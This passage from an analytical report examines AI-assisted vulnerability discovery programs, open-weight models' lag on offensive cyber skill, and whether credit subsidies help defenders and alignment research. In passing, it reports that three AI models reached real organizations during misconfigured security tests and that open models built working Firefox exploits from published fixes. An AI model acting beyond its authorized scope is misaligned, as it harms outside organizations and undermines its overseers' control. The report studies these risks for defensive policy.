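The partners' totals are far larger. CNA reported that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic's own scans found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical.

Only 33 organizations answered the survey behind these figures, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. On average, each reported about 3,900 flaws. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would fit if all of the roughly 200 members had similar results. But organizations that found many flaws may have been more likely to answer, and those with less software have fewer flaws to find, so the reported total of 129,000 is safer to use than any estimate for the whole program.

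Many of the flaws the partners found are probably in code that outsiders never see. By November, VulnCheck had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The 33 organizations reported more than 100,000 in four months, so a large share of their findings can't have been in the public count.

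Punto Informatico reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released, equal to about 7% of the combined 135,000 flaws. That is lower than the 12% for open-source projects in November, even though the companies control their own code. But a single patch can fix several flaws, and the companies may have left minor ones for later. If they focused on the 33,000 serious flaws, the patches would equal 28% of those, but the published figures don't show which flaws the patches fixed.

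The companies look much faster in absolute terms. Even if 600 of the patches were for open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, the 33 partners released about 8,700 others, or more than 260 each. The open-source projects averaged less than one.

### Why companies fix flaws faster than volunteers

Claude Security customers, which are businesses that scan their own code with publicly available models, patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7 in the product's first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source flaws. Anthropic's explanation is that a company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign a paid engineer who knows the code and has permission to change it. No outsider has to persuade anyone that the report is genuine or negotiate a publication date.

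Paid staff seem to matter more than whether the code is open. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs people to work on it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser.

Many other projects depend on one person. In Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Vlad Korsunsky, chief technology officer of the security company Tenable, says this happens when someone shares software they wrote to solve their own problem and businesses come to rely on it without anyone planning it. The maintainer then has to judge every security report, often in their spare time.

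Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a tool for transferring data with billions of installations. He told a Swedish technical meeting that each vulnerability report takes hours or days to assess, and that better reports take longer (Stenberg 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Different people run the same tools, so they report the same flaws. He said the models are great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding what makes one a security problem. Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. So for curl, a model that drafts patches would save less time than one that could reliably identify which reports matter.

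The quality of security reports to curl has improved. Stenberg ended the project's bug bounty, which paid for reports, in February 2026 after a flood of reports about invented flaws. By April those had stopped and he was getting more and more good reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). The good reports also exhausted curl's maintainers. To let them rest, curl stopped accepting security reports in July and resumed on 3 August, Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* reported.

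Other maintainers had the same problem with Anthropic's findings. Several told the company in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to match the pace of its reports to what maintainers can handle, and to contact a project before sending large numbers of findings.

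The same policy shortens their deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish details of high and critical ones after 30 days instead of 90, and of others after 45. Maintainers who are making progress may get two more weeks. Anthropic reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. Project Zero is moving to 30 days by 2028. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, predicted that maintainers would eventually "just burn out and give up" under Project Zero's rules. His warning seems most relevant to volunteers, because a company can add staff to meet a deadline.

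Two other programs suggest that maintainers act on reports more often when someone sorts them first. In one, GitHub and Microsoft used AI to search six open-source projects and produced 9,791 findings. After removing duplicates and having specialists check the rest, they sent the maintainers 99 private reports, each with a proposed fix, and the maintainers had resolved 55 by 15 November, according to Centrum.cz. That 56% rate comes from only six projects and from the best 1% of the findings, which the companies chose. Wolf and Cochran (2026) described the pilot in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, written for GitHub, which sells AI coding tools.

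OpenAI's Patch the Planet program works with maintainers throughout the process. It had developed and tested 661 patches by October, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them (69%), according to OpenAI figures cited in *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit*, an Albanian news report based on CyberScoop's coverage. These figures count only patches that OpenAI wrote, so they don't show how many flaws the program found and left unfixed.

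### OSS Scanner: reports without human review

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-generated findings to maintainers without anyone checking them first. Projects that opt in receive an initial scan and then periodic ones by Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos. Each report explains the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it. Maintainers can tell the scanner which parts to test and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports at any time. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund pays for the scans, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). Projects had submitted 116 applications by the time of the announcement.

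The main argument for the service is that Anthropic's queue for human review was leaving users exposed. Over six months the models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000, Infobae reported. A maintainer who knows the code may be able to check a possible flaw quickly. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's unedited model reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit.

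Anthropic tested an early version of its scanner by asking professional security testers to assess 97 findings, in 48 projects, that it had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met the company's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known flaws or other findings, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). About one report in eight would have wasted some of a maintainer's time. That's a low rate for an automated tool, though the testers weren't the maintainers, who might have judged more of the flaws unimportant.

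The strongest argument against OSS Scanner is that it moves the work of checking reports from Anthropic, which can pay for it, to maintainers, who are often unpaid. Anthropic concedes that reports may overstate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions. In the May review, outside firms didn't confirm the model's high or critical rating for more than a third of the flaws they checked. A maintainer who trusted every rating would have treated many minor flaws and some false positives as urgent.

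Duplicates may be a bigger problem than the test suggested. Infobae reported that, by early October, Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard lists 3,225. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings, and some because it had withdrawn them. If the two figures measure the same thing, about a third of the unreviewed reports that maintainers had to read were duplicates or were later withdrawn.

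The design limits some of this harm. Joining is voluntary, and unreviewed findings have no publication deadline, so a maintainer can ignore one without seeing it published a month later. The service is meant for established projects that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time for more. This protects overloaded maintainers, but it makes the service a poor fit for a widely used library with one exhausted volunteer, even though that library's users may need help more than most.

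Anthropic also benefits from the free scans it offers. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* pointed out that Anthropic relies heavily on open-source code, as does Google, which has run a similar free service since 2016. This reliance is a fairly good reason to expect both companies to keep paying for the scans.

### Have there been fewer attacks?

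No study appears to have shown that Glasswing or OSS Scanner reduced the number of successful attacks. In the clearest case of prevented harm that Anthropic has described, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. That case had little to do with software flaws. Anthropic did not name the bank, so outsiders can't check how much the model contributed.

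Real attacks also show why finding more flaws may not be enough. In late May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded attackers using an AI agent after breaking into systems through a flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code. The US cybersecurity agency had listed the flaw as under active attack on 23 April, according to the newsletter HaystackID. The flaw had therefore been public for at least a month, and the affected organizations needed faster protection more than better ways to find flaws.

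Anthropic's records could eventually support a better test. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details that lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic has not altered them. The list had 7,349 entries in November. When attackers use a previously unknown flaw in open-source software, researchers could look for it among the entries Anthropic has since revealed and compare the dates when the model found it, maintainers released a patch, and the attack began. If the patch came before the first attack, finding the flaw plausibly protected users who had installed the patch. A flaw still waiting for review when attackers used it would show the harm caused by slow triage.

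This test would miss attacks that a fix prevented. Researchers could estimate how many there were by comparing attack rates for projects Anthropic scanned early with rates for similar projects it scanned late. Attacks on any single project are rare, so the comparison would need many projects or a long period to show a difference.

### Did price or permission make the difference?

Glasswing gave its partners free credits and permission at the same time, so their results can't directly show which one mattered, but the size of the subsidy gives a clue. Even if the 33 organizations in the survey had used all of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered, the subsidy would have been about $775 per verified flaw, or about five hours of work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Large partners such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase would probably have paid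 that themselves.

The partners could not simply have bought access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's results suggest that the model made a difference. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing it, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. The comparison isn't perfect, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Several other partners also said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

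Permission may have mattered less for ordinary flaws. The Claude Security customers who patched over 2,100 of them had paid for a public model and needed no special approval. State of AI, a secondary source, reports that the security firm Aisle repeated some of Mythos Preview's discoveries with older, cheaper models. A flaw is easier to find once someone has already found it, so this doesn't show that the older models would have found the same flaws on their own. Anthropic believes public models can find many vulnerabilities, but not the most sophisticated ones, and are less effective at exploiting them. If that is right, permission mattered most for finding the hardest flaws and for proving that a flaw is dangerous.

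The permission also came with restrictions that may have slowed repairs. Quartz (2026) reported that, until May 2026, Glasswing's terms required partners to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic then let them share findings with open-source maintainers, regulators and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure. A partner that found a flaw in a shared open-source component in April may therefore have had to wait before telling its maintainers.

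Price was clearly an obstacle for small open-source projects. Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system cost just under $20,000, according to State of AI, and few volunteers could spend that on a scan. Anthropic paid for the scanning and for the firms that checked the results. Without that support, maintainers would probably have learned of most of the reported flaws later. It is less clear how many more flaws got fixed as a result, because maintainers were short of time both before and after the free scans began.

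Some of the 629 patches might also have happened anyway. Garrity found entries in Anthropic's records where a patch seemed to predate the report, and he cited an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic now counts a flaw as patched only if the fix came after its report. That removes the clearest cases but doesn't show that the report prompted the fix.

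Fixing reported flaws can also displace other work. When Project Zero consulted software vendors about shorter deadlines, some warned that they might have to fix its findings before more serious flaws reported by others. Volunteer maintainers face the same choice with fewer people. If a maintainer spends a week on ten moderate flaws from Anthropic and puts off a severe one from someone else, the dashboard shows ten more patches, but users may be worse off.

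OSS Scanner could be used to measure this. Because Anthropic can't scan every project at once, it could scan eligible applicants in random order, then compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups fixed, regardless of who reported them. The comparison would reflect both the ten flaws a maintainer patched and the severe one she put off.

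## Does the benefit stay with defenders and safety work?

Only part of it does. Companies that got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had nearly five months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking skill, which was long enough to repair software they run themselves. Most other defenders got comparable tools at about the same time as attackers. Outsiders got into a restricted program at least once, apparently without doing much harm. Alignment research also speeds up AI in general somewhat, though nobody has measured how much.

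### Reach and control

A program that admits more defenders will also admit more people who only claim to be defenders. Suppose 20,000 organizations apply and 1% of them are criminals. A check that rejects 95% of the criminals and 10% of the honest applicants admits 10 criminals and 17,820 defenders. A stricter check that rejects 99% of the criminals and half of the honest applicants admits 2 criminals and 9,900 defenders. The stricter check shuts out 7,920 more defenders to stop 8 more criminals, so it is worthwhile only if one criminal with the model does more harm than 990 defenders would prevent.

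Strict vetting is also most valuable when criminals can't get a comparable model elsewhere. If a model they can download would let them do 80% of the same harm, giving them the restricted model adds only the remaining 20%. The stricter check would then make sense only if a criminal with the restricted model did more harm than 4,950 defenders would prevent.

Anthropic has tried to avoid part of this trade-off by sharing the model's results instead of access to the model. It reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk. Since 21 August 2026, business customers of Claude Security have been able to choose a code repository for Mythos 5 to scan. They receive a list of flaws with the type, severity, model's confidence and a suggested fix for each, but they cannot prompt Mythos 5 themselves.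 They can use the models they already have to help write patches, and a person must approve every change. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

This design protects against misuse by a dishonest user and against harmful actions the model takes while working for an honest one. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) linked the design to Anthropic's disclosure in July that three of its models had reached real organizations during misconfigured security tests. A model that can only return a report has fewer chances to do that.

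Defenders lose some useful functions in exchange. A customer who doubts a finding cannot ask Mythos 5 for a working exploit to prove it, or ask whether the flaw matters given how the company has set up its network. The design also does little for an incident responder who needs to question a model during an attack. A list of flaws is also useful to an attacker if other people run the same code. Anthropic says the scans are for code that customers own, but did not explain in its announcement how it confirms ownership. Ownership is harder to confirm for open-source code, which anyone may copy.

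### When outsiders got in

In the best-documented breach of a restricted program, a small group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for attacks. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

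Better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented this, because the group did not apply. The login rules that Anthropic later attached to its access tiers make stolen accounts less useful, but a developer also has to control its own suppliers. There seems to be no public case of an approved defender using Glasswing or OpenAI's Daybreak for an attack. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because neither company would be eager to announce one.

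Governments can also cut off honest users. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, which led Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Defenders who relied on the model daily lost it, however carefully Anthropic had checked them. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, publishes models that nobody can withdraw in this way. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu argued strong defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams instead of staying with a few closed models. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

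### How long is the defenders' lead?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind leading closed models on cyber tasks, while the gap for open-weight models was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on company networks. In one that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considered the network tests weaker evidence because it had few of them.

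AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump in skill in April. At first they did not match it. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32% on a benchmark for writing exploits. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. The company announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber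 capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in a form with little protection against misuse, but added that defenders could benefit from these models too.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones, but others also found that GLM-5.3 was close behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap using an index by the research group Epoch AI. The gap is probably wider for long attacks with many stages. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

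Only people who receive the better model early get this kind of lead. Glasswing's launch partners had 143 days between 7 April and 28 August, when Z.ai's two-week delay ended. Businesses using Claude Security got Mythos 5 scans on 21 August, one week before the delay ended, and OpenAI made its $1 billion pledge six days after it ended. The later recipients may have had better models than GLM-5.3, but they had almost no head start on the flaws that GLM-5.3 can find.

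### Can defenders finish in time?

A flaw is closed in time if

f + p + u < L

where f is the time to find and triage it, p the time to write and release a patch, u the time for the patch to reach users, and L the lead, counted from the day the defender gets the model. The table below applies this to three kinds of software, with a lead of four months (120 days) or seven months (210 days). The 30 days for finding a flaw and the 14 days for a company to patch it are assumptions. The 90 days for the open-source patch is the usual disclosure deadline, and the pace of installation comes from the study that IBM and Red Hat cited.

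| | Online service run by its owner | Browser with weekly updates | Open-source library inside other companies' software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and triage | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Writing and releasing the patch | 14 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Reaching users | 1 day | 7 days | 358 days for half of them |
| Total | 45 days | 51 days | 478 days for half of them |
| Users protected after 4 months | Nearly all | Nearly all | None |
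| Users protected after 7 months | Nearly all | Nearly all | About 16% |

The company that runs its own service would finish with more than two months to spare even on the shorter lead. Even if the library's maintainers needed only 14 days to patch it, only about 14% of its users would have the fix after four months, because companies take so long to install it.

The browser column is too optimistic, because a published fix shows attackers where to look. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how quickly an unsophisticated attacker could use this by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October within a 48-hour limit, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about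 $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000 including setup and early experiments. With weekly updates, some users could be exposed for five or six days.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla patched it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. They recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster.

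This result matters for subsidies because a program that helps maintainers find more flaws also leads them to publish more fixes, which attackers can now study cheaply. Before late August, attackers needed considerable skill or access to a frontier model to study them quickly.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lead

Defenders' lead depends partly on what rival developers release. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). By Moonshot's figures, the released model solved 81% of the problems on a hard security benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported in November. The released model therefore kept most of its hacking skill,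 and another developer might not remove such data.

Open models are also cheap, so attackers get a low price without applying to anyone. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, in which a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average and OpenAI's most advanced Daybreak model completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models. Defenders can use the cheap model as well, and Vals's chief executive said the price gives them a strong reason to. A subsidy on a closed model adds little for tasks the cheap model can handle.

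Meanwhile, closed frontier models have become more capable. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result therefore does not prove that they could break into any well-defended company.

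Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the result to urge organizations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a comparable one would appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI wants defenders to have used its $1 billion in credits by early March, so some may still be using their credits when attackers already have a similar model.

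### Has the danger been exaggerated?

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it warned that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that the consequences could be severe. Attackers would then gain first wherever repairs are slow. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier view that such concerns were overstated. A few weeks before, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

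A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in what some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still largely held his view but said he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack: a criminal with the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software, though he thought it suited people who, like him, had already expected trouble.

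If he is right that attackers are slow to use new models, defenders have more time than the release dates suggest, and late credits can still help. The October disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders, attackers or both may have found the disclosed flaws. The number of successful attacks on software that defenders had not yet fixed would be better evidence.

### Does alignment research speed up AI in general?

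Alignment research can make models more useful as well as safer, and developers can spend any extra revenue on building the next ones. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The company then used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money into AI.

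Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, disputed in 2023 that this made the research harmful. He argued that simpler techniques worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, so the companies would have had useful products anyway. Without the method, he thought, people would have underestimated their models for longer and faced more abrupt progress later. He also warned against treating every improvement in the method as progress on alignment. The disagreement is again about additionality, in this case how much sooner useful chatbots arrived because alignment researchers had done this work. Nobody can test this directly, so the answer depends largely on how quickly one thinks other techniques would have replaced the method.

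The overlap is easier to measure in benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many safety scores rose closely with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as an advance in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Ren and colleagues proposed defining safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

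If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, differences in capability account for 81% of the variation in models' safety scores (0.9 squared is 0.81). Only the remaining 19% can reflect the effect of a new safety technique.

This finding shows that scores on such benchmarks tend to improve as models become more capable, with or without special effort, so subsidizing work on them probably achieves little that would not have happened anyway. It does not show that the work speeds up AI. A property that correlates strongly with capability can also still matter. For example, a model that makes fewer factual mistakes because it knows more is safer for someone asking about medicine. But a funder with limited credits would do more by supporting work on problems that greater capability leaves unsolved or makes worse, such as a model's ability to hide what it is doing.

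Most projects that fit a $1,000 credit grant carry little risk of speeding up AI development. A researcher who shows that a model flatters its users helps the developer fix a fault, which may improve the product slightly. The automated research described earlier carries more risk. The agents that trained sycophancy out of small models work by raising a score, and the same setup could raise a score for coding or mathematics. Subsidizing better research agents for alignment probably also improves agents for AI development, unless the tools stay private.

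The companies also subsidize science in general, without aiming to favour safety. OpenAI's free ChatGPT for 100,000 academics is part of a $250 million initiative for outside scientific research that runs through 2027, according to R&D World. That is about six times the roughly $40 million that OpenAI and Anthropic together have put into outside alignment research since 2023. Anthropic also offers free API credits through its AI for Science program, mainly for the life sciences. Some of this support may protect people, for instance by speeding up the search for new drugs, but most of it subsidizes wider use of AI. That may be worthwhile, but it does little to put protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

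### When the relative gain is positive

A cyber subsidy widens the defenders' lead if its recipients get the model well before attackers have an equivalent, can repair what it finds, and control how quickly the repairs reach users. The large software companies in Glasswing came closest to meeting these conditions in April 2026, at least for services they run themselves. Maintainers of an open-source library meet the last condition only if the companies that use it install updates much faster than they do now. Until then, they can reduce the risk by keeping fixes private until release and grouping them so users have fewer updates to install, although grouping delays some repairs.

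The rules on who can use a subsidized model should change as defenders' lead over attackers shrinks. At first, when attackers have nothing similar, a developer can justify giving direct access to a few carefully checked organizations and sharing findings with many more. Anthropic followed this order, but its business customers waited four and a half months for Mythos scans, which used up almost the whole lead. Once an open model can do the same work, strict checks on that capability mostly delay honest users, and the developer should reserve them for what its newest model can do that open models cannot.

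For alignment research, the relative gain is most likely to be positive when the work concerns failures that won't disappear as models improve, and when the results help people detect those failures more than they help sell the product. Before awarding credits for work on a benchmark, a developer could check the first condition cheaply by running the benchmark on a few dozen existing models and calculating how closely the scores follow general capability. It could then give priority to proposals where the correlation is weak.

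## Would cash or another form of support do more than credits?

Cash would probably fix more flaws in open-source software than the same sum in credits, because checking reports and getting patches accepted takes paid time. In the example below, about ten times as many serious flaws get fixed when half of a $10 million fund pays people as when 95% of it buys tokens. Credits suit recipients who already have staff, such as a bank, or a salaried academic with an experiment ready to run. Researchers who need to see inside a closed model need permission, which neither cash nor credits provide.

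### Why developers give credits

A dollar of credit costs a developer much less than a dollar to honour, whereas a dollar of cash costs a dollar.

Credits can also bring in customers. In early 2026 Anthropic offered up to 10,000 open-source maintainers six free months of a Claude subscription that normally costs $200 a month, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026). If 10,000 had joined, their subscriptions would have been worth $12 million at the normal price. Serving them would have cost about $1.8 million at Anthropic's average of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If one in ten had then paid for a year, the company would have taken in $2.4 million. Heavy users of a flat-price plan cost more than average to serve, so the return may be lower, but the offer could plausibly have paid for itself even if it improved no software.

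Credits can also bring a company more publicity than cash, since a pledge of $100 million in credits makes a better headline than the $15 million or so it would cost to provide. The security technologist Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), and complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details.

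Developers can also monitor how credits are used. Every request paid for with credits goes through the developer's servers, where staff can look for misuse and cut off an account. With cash, a defender could instead rent computers and run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Monitoring benefits the public as well as the company. OpenAI wrote in April that access to advanced cyber skills should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

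OpenAI said it was starting with defenders who have great responsibility but lack the resources of the largest companies, and that it wanted them to act before attackers caught up. Anthropic pointed out that volunteers and nonprofits maintain much widely used software and may lack the money or people to defend it.

Credits directly address only a shortage of money, but the recipients in both accounts are also short of staff. Axios likewise reported that operators of essential services have long lacked budget, manpower and time.

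### Depending on one supplier

OpenAI does not extend or renew its research credits. When a free plan ends, a maintainer who has built a daily routine around it has to pay, switch to another supplier or give up the routine.

Dependence on one company's model hardly matters for a single search of a codebase, since the findings stay useful after the credits run out. Switching models is also easier than switching most business software, because models from different companies take in and return ordinary text, and open-weight models are now good enough for much of the work. Dependence is a bigger problem when a project has a model check every change, or when a researcher has to repeat an old experiment on the same model.

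Some support leaves a project with tools that keep working without an AI model, whatever model access later costs. Under OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits used a free tool to add an automatic check to python.org's development process. They also fixed everything the check flagged, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

The provider can also change or end its offer. Under the August 2026 rules of its AI for Science program, which gives credits for scientific research, not safety work, Anthropic can cancel, change or suspend the program at its sole discretion. Recipients agree not to bring claims if it does, and the company limits its liability to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less. Such terms are common for free offers, but they make credits a poor basis for a three-year doctoral project.

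### Can a recipient criticise the giver?

Medicine has the best evidence on how industry money affects research. A 2017 Cochrane review pooled earlier comparisons of drug and device studies and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often than others. The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, so the difference probably came from less visible choices, such as which treatment to compare a drug with.

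There is less evidence on AI. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that technology companies use research funding much as tobacco companies did, to improve their image and influence which questions academics ask. They found that more than half of the computer science faculty at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The finding shows how common these ties are, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions.

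A $1,000 credit grant probably puts less pressure on a researcher than a drug company's payment for a trial, which can support a whole department. A researcher who criticises Anthropic can still buy the same tokens. She has more to lose if she wants something she can't buy, such as a fellowship, an exemption from the usage policy or early access to a model.

The published terms do not require recipients of research credits to get their papers approved. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* says the company welcomes publications about its API, including ones that help people understand its weaknesses. For papers on security or misuse, OpenAI says it may "take appropriate actions to protect our users", but does not explain what these are. Someone who finds a way past the safeguards might reasonably worry about losing her account. OpenAI also asks researchers to report security problems through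 its disclosure program, which is normal practice.

Recipients of Anthropic's science credits also let the company use their names and photographs in promotion worldwide, forever, and agree to take part in surveys and interviews. Applicants to OpenAI's *Codex open source fund*, which offers projects up to $25,000 in API credits, accept that OpenAI may already be developing similar ideas or may do so later. Lawyers write clauses like that to prevent lawsuits, but they give a small team with a new product idea a reason to hesitate.

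The choice of recipients may influence research more than any condition on publishing. Anthropic favours its own priority topics, can reject an application for alignment credits for any reason, and does not explain its decisions. All funders have priorities, but unlike most, Anthropic sells the product under study. If it rejected a proposal to study how often its safeguards block honest users, the researcher would not know whether the topic had counted against her.

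An intermediary can choose who receives credits. The Data Sciences Institute at the University of Toronto offers researchers awards of up to $100,000 in Claude tokens, a hundred times Anthropic's standard grant, to spend within 12 months. The institute chooses the recipients and adds no restrictions to Anthropic's own, according to its *Claude API Credit Award*. This makes the choice of topics more independent, but the researchers still rely on one supplier's models and terms.

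### Which support removes which obstacle?

| Support | Obstacle it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Price of tokens | Shortage of staff; limits on access |
| Cash for maintainers and triage | Shortage of paid time | Limits on access to withheld models |
| Independent research grants | Lack of salaries and computing; the developer's control over topics | Limits on access to closed models |
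| Cloud computing for open-weight models | Cost of computing; lack of access to a model's internals | Questions about a particular closed model |
| Lasting discounts | Uncertainty about future prices | Exclusion of groups with no budget |
| Legal right of access | Dependence on the developer's permission | Cost of the research itself |

Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation project that received part of Anthropic's $4 million in donations, is an example of what cash can buy. In 2025 it paid out more than $7 million. It spent over $3.5 million of this on security engineers at major open-source foundations, $1.75 million on strengthening the registries from which programmers download code, and $1.25 million on more than 60 security audits, according to Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. The audits therefore cost at most about $20,800 each on average.

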